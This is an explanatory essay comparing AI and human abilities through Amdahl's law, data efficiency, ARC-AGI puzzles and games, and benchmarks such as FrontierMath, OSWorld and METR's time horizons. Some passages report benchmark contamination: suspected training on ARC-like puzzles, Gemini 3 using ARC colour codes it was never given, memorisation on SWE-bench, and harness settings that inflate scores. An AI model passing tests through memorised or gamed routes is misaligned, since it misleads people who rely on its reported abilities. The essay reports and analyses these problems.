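A project might take 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for deliveries, tests and other people's approval. If thinking runs 50 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 1.6 and the project takes 21.6 days, making it about 4.6 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times faster, because the 20 days of waiting would remain. Halving the waiting while thinking runs 50 times faster would help more, cutting the project to 11.6 days and making it about 8.6 times faster.

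The law assumes that people carry out the project the same way as before, and it doesn't limit how many projects they can run at once. It is a good guide to how soon one project will finish, but a poor guide to how much an organisation with fast AI can do in a year.

Software is a useful test because programmers rarely have to wait for deliveries or chemical reactions. One of the most impressive results so far is the conversion of Bun, Jarred Sumner's program for running JavaScript, in under two weeks. The new version has 500,000 lines, or about 5 million tokens at ten tokens a line. One copy of a model writing 100 tokens a second could produce that in 14 hours. So if the work took most of the two weeks, writing the final text took only a small part of that time, even if one copy did it all. The rest presumably went on reading the old code, testing the new code and fixing mistakes. The project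 suited AI unusually well because the existing program already showed what the new one had to do.

Ordinary software projects have gained much less. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30% if coding had previously taken about 36% of the time. That share is believable, since programmers also decide what to build, review changes and deal with users. But coding activity isn't the same as coding speed, because some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed. Downloads also depend on how much time users have to try new programs, which more releases can't increase.

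Human review is likely to cause delays because people read much more slowly than models write. At 238 words a minute, about 19 people would have to read continuously to keep up with one copy of a model that writes 4,500 words a minute, and code usually takes longer to check than prose takes to read. A company can reduce the delay by having another model review the code, or eliminate it by releasing the code without review. Either way, the company will finish sooner, but its programmers will know less about what the software does.

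## How much data machines and people need to learn

Language models write faster than any person, but they also read far more than any person before they can write well. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, who say that language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Recent models exceed that range. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, the ratio to the child's total is

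(15 × 10¹² tokens × 0.75 words/token) / 10⁸ words ≈ 110,000

The Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of 270,000. Many companies no longer publish this figure for their strongest models.

A hundred million words in thirteen years is about 21,000 a day, or a little over two hours of steady talk. At that pace, a child would need nearly 1.5 million years to get through Llama 3's training text. Barak and Edelman imagined an office worker who would need 500,000 years (not the 5 million they printed) to get through a trillion tokens. That worker would need 7.5 million years for Llama 3's 15 trillion.

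### What a machine learns from a child's supply of words

These ratios compare learners who end up knowing different things. A thirteen-year-old usually speaks one or two languages, while Llama 3 can write in several, program, and answer law exam questions. Sample efficiency compares how much data learners need to reach the same level of skill, so a fairer test is to give a model only as many words as a child gets and see what it learns.

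The BabyLM Challenge, held since 2023, is a contest to train language models on limited amounts of text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) set budgets of 10 million and 100 million words in their call for papers, *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*. At 21,000 words a day, a child would hear 10 million words in about 16 months. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the small-budget category drew more entries in the first round than the other two categories combined, probably because it needed the least computing.

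Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo won the contest in both 2023 and 2024. Their 2023 model had a higher average score on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Their 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. One of the tests presents pairs of sentences, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The winning models got about 85% of these pairs right after training on 100 million words. Individual people agree with the intended answers about 89% of the time.

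A model can learn most of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, and it needs the rest of its training text mainly for other things. Yian Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that models learned most features of grammar from 10 to 100 million words but needed far more text to acquire common-sense knowledge. Margondai and colleagues likewise say that even systems designed to learn from as little text as a child hears rarely match models trained on large collections of text.

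The winners also had an advantage over children because they went over the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2024 the organisers found that scores rose strongly with how much computing a team used, even though no team had more words. For 2025 they limited teams to ten passes through the data. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also announced a category in which a model learns from a teacher who adapts the material to it, much as parents do when they repeat a word that a toddler got wrong.

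### Do children get more data through their senses?

Children also see, hear and touch things, which the word count leaves out. LeCun, who wants machines to learn from video, made the best-known estimate of how much they see. In 2024 he assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, that the two optic nerves have a million fibres each, and that every fibre carries 10 bytes per second. The total is

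16,000 hours × 3,600 s/hour × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He compared this with a language model's training data of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and concluded that the child had seen about 50 times more data. In later talks he assumed only one byte per fibre per second and more training text, which made the two totals roughly equal, at about 10¹⁴ bytes.

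So the child's lead depends on how much one optic fibre carries, and even more on whether we count what reaches the eye or what the child uses. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for deliberate human activity, the same 16,000 hours would come to only 72 million bytes, less than the text of a few hundred books. The amount of data a child learns from is probably between this figure and the raw count. Most of the raw bytes teach her nothing new, because one second of looking at a kitchen is nearly identical to the next, but she can learn from things she never deliberately attends to.

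Blind children provide a more direct test, because they receive almost none of the visual data LeCun counted. Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 children blind from birth with those of several thousand sighted children. The blind children were on average about half a year behind, with wide variation, but used much the same kinds of words. Blind children can even learn words about sight. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who raised her hands when told to "look up", while blindfolded sighted children raised their heads. She had worked out that "look" means exploring with whatever sense one has.

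Blind children don't appear to need many more words to learn language than sighted children do, as they should if the volume of visual data explained why children need so few. However, blind children still handle objects, move around and talk with people who respond to them, and no text-only model does any of this. The evidence therefore counts more against LeCun's arithmetic than against his view that machines need to learn from the physical world.

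Attempts to give models a child's experience have had mixed results. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one small child wore on his head. It learned to match a number of common words with the right pictures, though it was far from speaking. The BabyLM competition added a category for models that learn from pictures and text together, but no team beat the organisers' baseline models in 2024. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a physical environment, so this result doesn't show how much a model could learn by acting in one.

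### Did evolution do the learning in advance?

A foal can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from experience. Perhaps children also need little data because evolution has already supplied much of what they know. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution would then correspond to the long first stage of a model's training, and a child's few years of experience to the short final stage.

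Evolution can't have stored anything close to a large language model's training data in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Llama 3's training text, at 2 bytes per token, is about 40,000 times larger. Most of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain. These limits fit Chollet's view that our genes hold only a limited amount of knowledge.

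Evolution could still have supplied a very good way of learning. A few inborn rules about what to pay attention to, such as faces, voices and moving objects, might save a child an enormous amount of experience. Finding such a design took trial and error over countless animals' lives, none of which is counted in the child's 100 million words. Models also benefit from earlier work. Engineers spent decades finding network designs that learn well, and the training text contains ideas that took people thousands of years to work out. A comparison that counts evolution for humans should also count this work for models, but there is no obvious common unit for measuring them.

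People's ability to learn quickly matters most when a task is new to them. Researchers can test this ability directly, without estimating what a learner has absorbed since birth.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a test of this kind. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

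One task in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) resembles a toddler's shape sorter with blocks of the wrong size. The grid contains some coloured objects and a rectangular framed area with holes. The solver has to crop the picture to the framed area, resize the objects and put each one into the hole that matches its shape. Each step is easy on its own, but it is hard to notice from a handful of examples that they all happen at once.

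Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, paying each a fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 per correct answer. Participants solved 62% of the grids they attempted, typically taking 2.2 minutes for a correct answer. Their performance had no clear relationship to their jobs, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. The final set includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the common statement that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 refers to what the group solved collectively. An average person scores about 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

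People can also solve almost all of the original ARC puzzles from 2019. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online attempted each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them.

Machines did badly on both versions until developers let them work on each puzzle for longer. Between 2020 and early 2024, companies increased the scale of their language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% to about 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. No system scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, but by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, along with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Margondai and colleagues still list ARC-AGI-2 as a clear human advantage, but they rely on scores from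 2025.

The puzzles may no longer have been new to the models by then. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes how a developer can get round them. A model invents similar puzzles, solves them and trains on the correct solutions. After millions of rounds, hardly any puzzle of this kind will be unfamiliar. The foundation thinks something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model wrote in its working that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is the colour code of the ARC puzzles, but the testers had given the model only numbers and had never mentioned ARC.

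A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles may need only three examples of a new one, but Chollet counts the million earlier puzzles as experience too.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. In one game, tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. A first-time player has to find out by trial and error which shape she controls, where to go and what the guards do. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

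The foundation made 135 of these games, and 25 of them are public. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in those 25. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random to check that luck alone would almost never complete any level after the first.

To measure human performance, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and had ten people try each game. Half of the attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished it, though six or more finished many of the games. Here too, "humans solve 100%" means that at least two people solved each game, although a typical participant did not solve them all.

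A system earns points for completing levels in few actions. Its score on one level is

(human actions / system's actions)²

with a small bonus at most for doing better than people. If a person needs 10 actions and a system needs 100, the system gets 1% for that level. The human figure was originally the second-best of the ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. By April 2026 the foundation had replaced it with roughly the median of those who completed the level, which is easier to match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had first received 0.25% and now stood at 0.5%, the best score of any model at the time.

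The scores rose very quickly over the next six months. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives two of the steps on the way.

| Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's common set-up | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC Prize's common set-up | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's common set-up | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | ARC Prize's common set-up | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard harness | 62.7% |
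| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model playing the same games through different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model in the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

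OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. It reported a score of 38.3% with both settings on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the official 7.8%, but the two figures probably come from different sets of games, since the increase would be nearly fivefold and OpenAI's title refers to a tripling. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if companies report them clearly, and that only software made for the benchmark is off limits.

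The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since it treats them all alike. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the people in San Francisco kept their memories between moves. Many news reports made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. Being able to remember mattered more than thinking for longer. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness, according to the same article.

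### What the games do and don't measure

Astra, in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. In the spring it wrote that machines were still far from highly efficient adaptation, at least the kind that leads to major innovations. That may still be true of major innovations, but it is no longer true of small, unfamiliar games.

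The score counts moves but not the computation between them, which is expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. The score also excludes earlier training. Astra needed fewer moves than a person to learn the rules of a maze, but it had already trained on vastly more text than a person could read. Whether that makes it the more efficient learner depends on whether one counts only the data from the game or also everything each learner took in beforehand.

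Practice may also have helped here. ARC Prize keeps its test games private and makes them different from the public ones, so developers can't train on the test games, though they can still train a model to explore, guess at rules and recover from mistakes in similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle made of common elements before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

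ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim the model is AGI. The games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a definite goal. A player can also restart a level after a mistake.

### When one education serves a million copies

Counted per working mind, AI models now learn from less data than people do, because a company can train a model once and run many copies of it. If it runs a million copies of a model trained on 11 trillion words, the training comes to 11 million words per copy, about a ninth of what a child hears by thirteen. Every child has to start from the beginning, so a million children hear up to 100 trillion words between them.

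For this reason, the ratio of 110,000 overstates the economic importance of sample efficiency. A billion dollars is a lot to spend on training one translator, but it comes to ten dollars per user if a hundred million people use the model. Specialised skills can also be copied this way. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a company could train one copy on many lifetimes of simulated or recorded experience, then make as many copies of it as customers want and halt them when demand falls.

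Sharing the burden of learning only helps if the data exist, however. Copies gain most from sharing when data are scarce for any one person but plentiful for a large group. If a driver finds a mattress on the motorway once in 20 years, a fleet of 100,000 self-driving cars that each drive as much as she does would find about 14 a day, and every car could learn from all of them.

Events that happen to the whole world at once are different. There have been about five pandemics of influenza or Covid since 1918, and a million copies of a model would have seen the same five. Statistics sets a limit that no amount of intelligence removes. If something has gone well n times out of n, and the trials are independent, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about

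3 / n

Showing that a new way of running a power grid fails less than once in 10,000 storms would take about 30,000 storms without a failure. A model might need fewer if it understood why grids fail, and people in charge of dangerous equipment rely on such understanding too. But the result would then depend on the quality of the explanation, which reading more text won't necessarily improve.

Data is also scarce when experiments are slow. In the 1960s, researchers in Michigan randomly assigned 123 children to attend a special preschool or not, and they were still comparing the two groups when the participants were forty. Extra copies of a model couldn't have produced the results sooner, just as they couldn't shorten a five-year drug trial. Simulation can avoid the wait only where someone already knows the rules to simulate. People know the rules of chess and most of the rules that govern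 circuits, but they know much less about the rules that govern how children develop.

Data can also be scarce because nobody has paid to collect them. *ARC-AGI-3* says that today's reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered it well and its answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions. Building such checks for other fields is expensive, so companies will do it first where they expect to earn the money back. They may never do it for a regional dispute over fishing rights, though a new official can learn enough about the dispute in a few months to be useful.

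Models can sometimes learn from very little data if it is well organised. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model learned in context to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But to write the grammar, a linguist first had to live among the speakers and learn the language from them.

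In an entirely new situation, such as the first weeks of an epidemic or a financial panic, there is little data and no written guide, and the records of earlier crises may mislead. Astra's results suggest that a machine can now work out unfamiliar rules quickly when it can try something, see the result at once and start again if it fails. But in an epidemic, the effects of closing schools take weeks to appear, other things change in the meantime, and the government can't go back and try leaving them open.

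## Where machines beat people now and where they do not

In a July 2026 survey of the field, Margondai and colleagues still listed coping with unfamiliar problems, staying reliable through long projects, knowing when one is likely to be wrong, learning from little data, and physical work as human advantages. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and newer results have overtaken some of it.

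The table gives a recent result for each of nine abilities. The scores for GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI's own, taken from its *GPT-6 Astra* and two news reports, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The figure for long projects comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the memory score from *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), and the research result from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (2026). Margondai and colleagues collected the figures for calibration and household robots.

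| Ability and test | Human baseline | AI result | Who measured it | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 19% for an average team, on easier problems (2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI, in ASCII.jp | A computer can check every answer |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 65% for specialists (2023) | Over 90%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Google | Multiple choice |
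| Software (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | None given | 57.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI, in ASCII.jp | Compares models only with each other |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | About 72% on the original version (2024) | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI, in Business Standard | The two versions have different tasks |
| Long projects (time horizon) | Skilled people's working time sets the scale | At least 16 hours at 50% success, Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | METR | Too few long tasks to measure more |
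| Original research (two unpublished questions) | The authors' own papers | Both results rejected, Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | Kirgis and colleagues | Only two cases |
| Calibration (Humanity's Last Exam) | None on the same questions | Errors above 70 points (early 2025) | The test's makers, in Margondai and colleagues | Old models |
| Memory across sessions | 10 out of 10, by definition | 0 out of 10, GPT-5 (October 2025) | Hendrycks and colleagues | No later official score |
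| Household robotics | 100%, by assumption | 12% of tasks (2026) | Stanford's AI Index, in Margondai and colleagues | Nobody timed or scored people |

### Questions with definite answers

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The hardest problems, Tier 4, resemble research. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4, and 14 months later Astra solved nearly all of it. In between, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, corrected the set, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The errors probably made the early scores too low, but they can't explain such a large jump. Even if 42% of the problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

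The human baseline is much weaker evidence. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight small teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to solve 23 easier problems. The average team solved 19%, and at least one team solved about 35%. Specialists with several weeks would surely have done better. So Astra is far better than mathematicians working under a short time limit, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against the right specialist with enough time.

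The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a cleaner comparison because its problems are new each year and all contestants get the same amount of time. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. The contest's officials certified the 2025 result, whereas companies reported most of the other AI scores themselves.

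AI systems have since produced results outside of tests. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns what quantum computers can speed up. The second is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Some of the other results are still candidates, such as proposed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain logic problems are.

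GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In 2023, specialists got 65% right in their own field, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. The best model at the time got 39%, and about a year later OpenAI's o3 got 87.7%.

In one medical comparison, the human baseline was unfairly low. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, the cases were unusually hard, and the researchers did not let the doctors search the internet or ask a colleague. Doctors treating a patient with a rare disease can normally do both.

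### Software and office work

Models sometimes do well on programming tests because they have seen the problems before. In one popular test, SWE-bench, models must fix real bugs in public software. According to research that Margondai and colleagues cite, models can often name the faulty file from the bug report alone, and they do this far more often for projects in the test than for others, which is a sign of memorisation.

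Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can finish a job using a command line. In ASCII.jp's figures for version 4.0, Astra is just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%). Customers can use such scores to choose between models, but can't tell from them whether any of the models would beat a good programmer.

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with people on 1,320 pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and professionals judged the results without knowing which came from AI. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, so the judges preferred the expert's version only about 15% of the time. That is a large change in roughly a year, although OpenAI tested its own model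 and the judges often disagreed. The tasks also come with a complete brief, whereas in many jobs finding out what the client wants takes a good deal of work.

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On the original version, from 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected edition, slightly above the human score. Astra's 72.6% on the new version doesn't show that it matches people, because the similar human score comes from a different test.

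Astra isn't obviously quick at this work either. According to Business Standard, it took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. Older surveys often cite the best agents' score of roughly 30% on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks. The newer scores are higher, but the tests are too different to calculate a rate of progress.

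### Ten abilities, ten points each

A collection of separate tests can't show whether a system has the whole range of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues try to measure that range directly. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, which is stricter than matching a typical person on most tasks. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores tended to rise and fall together.

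Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from this theory and make each worth 10 points out of 100. They divide each ability into narrower ones. For long-term memory storage, for example, a system can earn up to 4 points for linking facts, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. For one question, the model has to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI.

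| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and almost full marks in general knowledge, but it scores zero for storing new memories. It would be very strange for a person to be widely read and excellent at calculus but unable to remember yesterday. A third of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't take in.

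Both models score only three out of ten on speed, even though models read thousands of times faster than people. Each of the ten speed tests is worth one point, and the models pass only reading, writing and arithmetic. They get no points for the rest, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that GPT-5 is much faster than people with text and numbers but slower at some tasks that involve sound, pictures or using a computer.

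The scoring also gives no credit for being better than a well-educated adult. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same credit as one that reads at a person's speed. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean GPT-5 is a little over half as capable as a person. Burnell and colleagues propose ranking systems against a sample of adults. This would be more informative, but it also couldn't distinguish between systems that beat everyone in the sample.

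Adding up the ten scores is questionable, because a sum lets strong parts make up for weak ones, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. If they had multiplied the scores, GPT-5 would have got zero. They acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

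The score of zero depends on what counts as the system. The model alone would almost automatically score near zero, because its weights don't change in use. Zero seems too harsh for the whole product, since ChatGPT could already save notes about its users in 2025, and a user might well have got the grocery list back. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such tools as workarounds that hide the weakness, because a long record takes a lot of computation to reread and won't scale to weeks of experience.

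Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Someone who can repeat a list of digits backwards can usually also keep track of a complicated instruction, because these abilities go together in people, but they may not go together in a model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behavior in matching practical tasks. The two rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they were opposite.

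Nobody seems to have published an official score for a newer model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relies on their original scores. This matters for the argument about Astra because Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may later date AGI to about the time of this model. By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra would first have to pass the memory tests.

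### How long a job a model can finish

METR's time horizon measures a different kind of generality, the ability to keep a project on course. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a large collection, most of them in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

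A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on only about half of 16-hour tasks, so a company can't assume it is safe to leave the model alone with a two-day job. If b is 1, the model's success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of up to four hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord that also puts the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% one. The 99% figure is much less certain, because it depends on the exact shape of the curve for tasks that a model hardly ever fails.

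The horizon also depends on whom METR times. In its original 2025 study, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than the people who maintained it. A model with a horizon of ten hours based on newcomers' times might have one of only an hour or two based on the times of people who know the code.

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, of about 14.5 hours. METR corrected this to about 12 hours in March. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. A reliable estimate requires many tasks that the model fails. If a model passes nearly everything up to ten hours and the collection has only five tasks longer than 16, one more success among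 those five could add many hours to the estimate.

Even well below 16 hours, the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new collection of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The estimates also depend on the method of analysis, and the March correction lowered those for recent models by up to 20%.

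Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth in the time horizon up to half an hour probably exaggerated progress, but the horizon kept growing at least as fast afterwards, when each doubling was harder, which makes recent progress look more impressive.

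### Two hours against thirty-two

In a 2024 experiment, whether AI agents or human experts did better depended on the time allowed. METR's RE-Bench is a set of AI engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip, with each solution scored for quality. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

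The 32 hours combine eight-hour attempts by several people, so the experiment didn't test how one person would do with four days on a problem. METR compared the best of these attempts with the best of many attempts by an agent. People made better use of extra time. The agents began much faster but then gained little, while people could notice that an approach had failed and try a different one.

That result is dated. METR used RE-Bench's problems in its time-horizon tests, where they count as eight-hour tasks, and by early 2026 its horizon estimates had exceeded eight hours. Models have evidently become much better at using time. But a horizon is a pass-or-fail measure, so it can't show whether people or models would win the 32-hour contest today.

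The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from daily work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's curve. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected from METR's chart. Real requests are often vague, and many depend on things that only colleagues know. However, employees probably also give better models harder work, which would make progress look slower than it was.

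METR has responded by changing its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a large update published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress is still exponential where a computer can check the result, but models do worse where someone has to use judgement.

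### Doing the engineering and judging the research

Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement by giving agents questions from two machine-learning papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors reviewed the two results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

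Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens. Authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question, but they also know best what a good answer requires. The engineering is the more surprising part of the result, because a few years earlier a research assistant would have needed months to learn it.

Newsroom America describes two more tests of this kind from METR's update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tests need human judges, so the results are partly a matter of opinion, but the researchers' unanimous rejection is hard to dismiss because they would have used the work.

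AI can speed up research a lot without choosing its direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than replace them.

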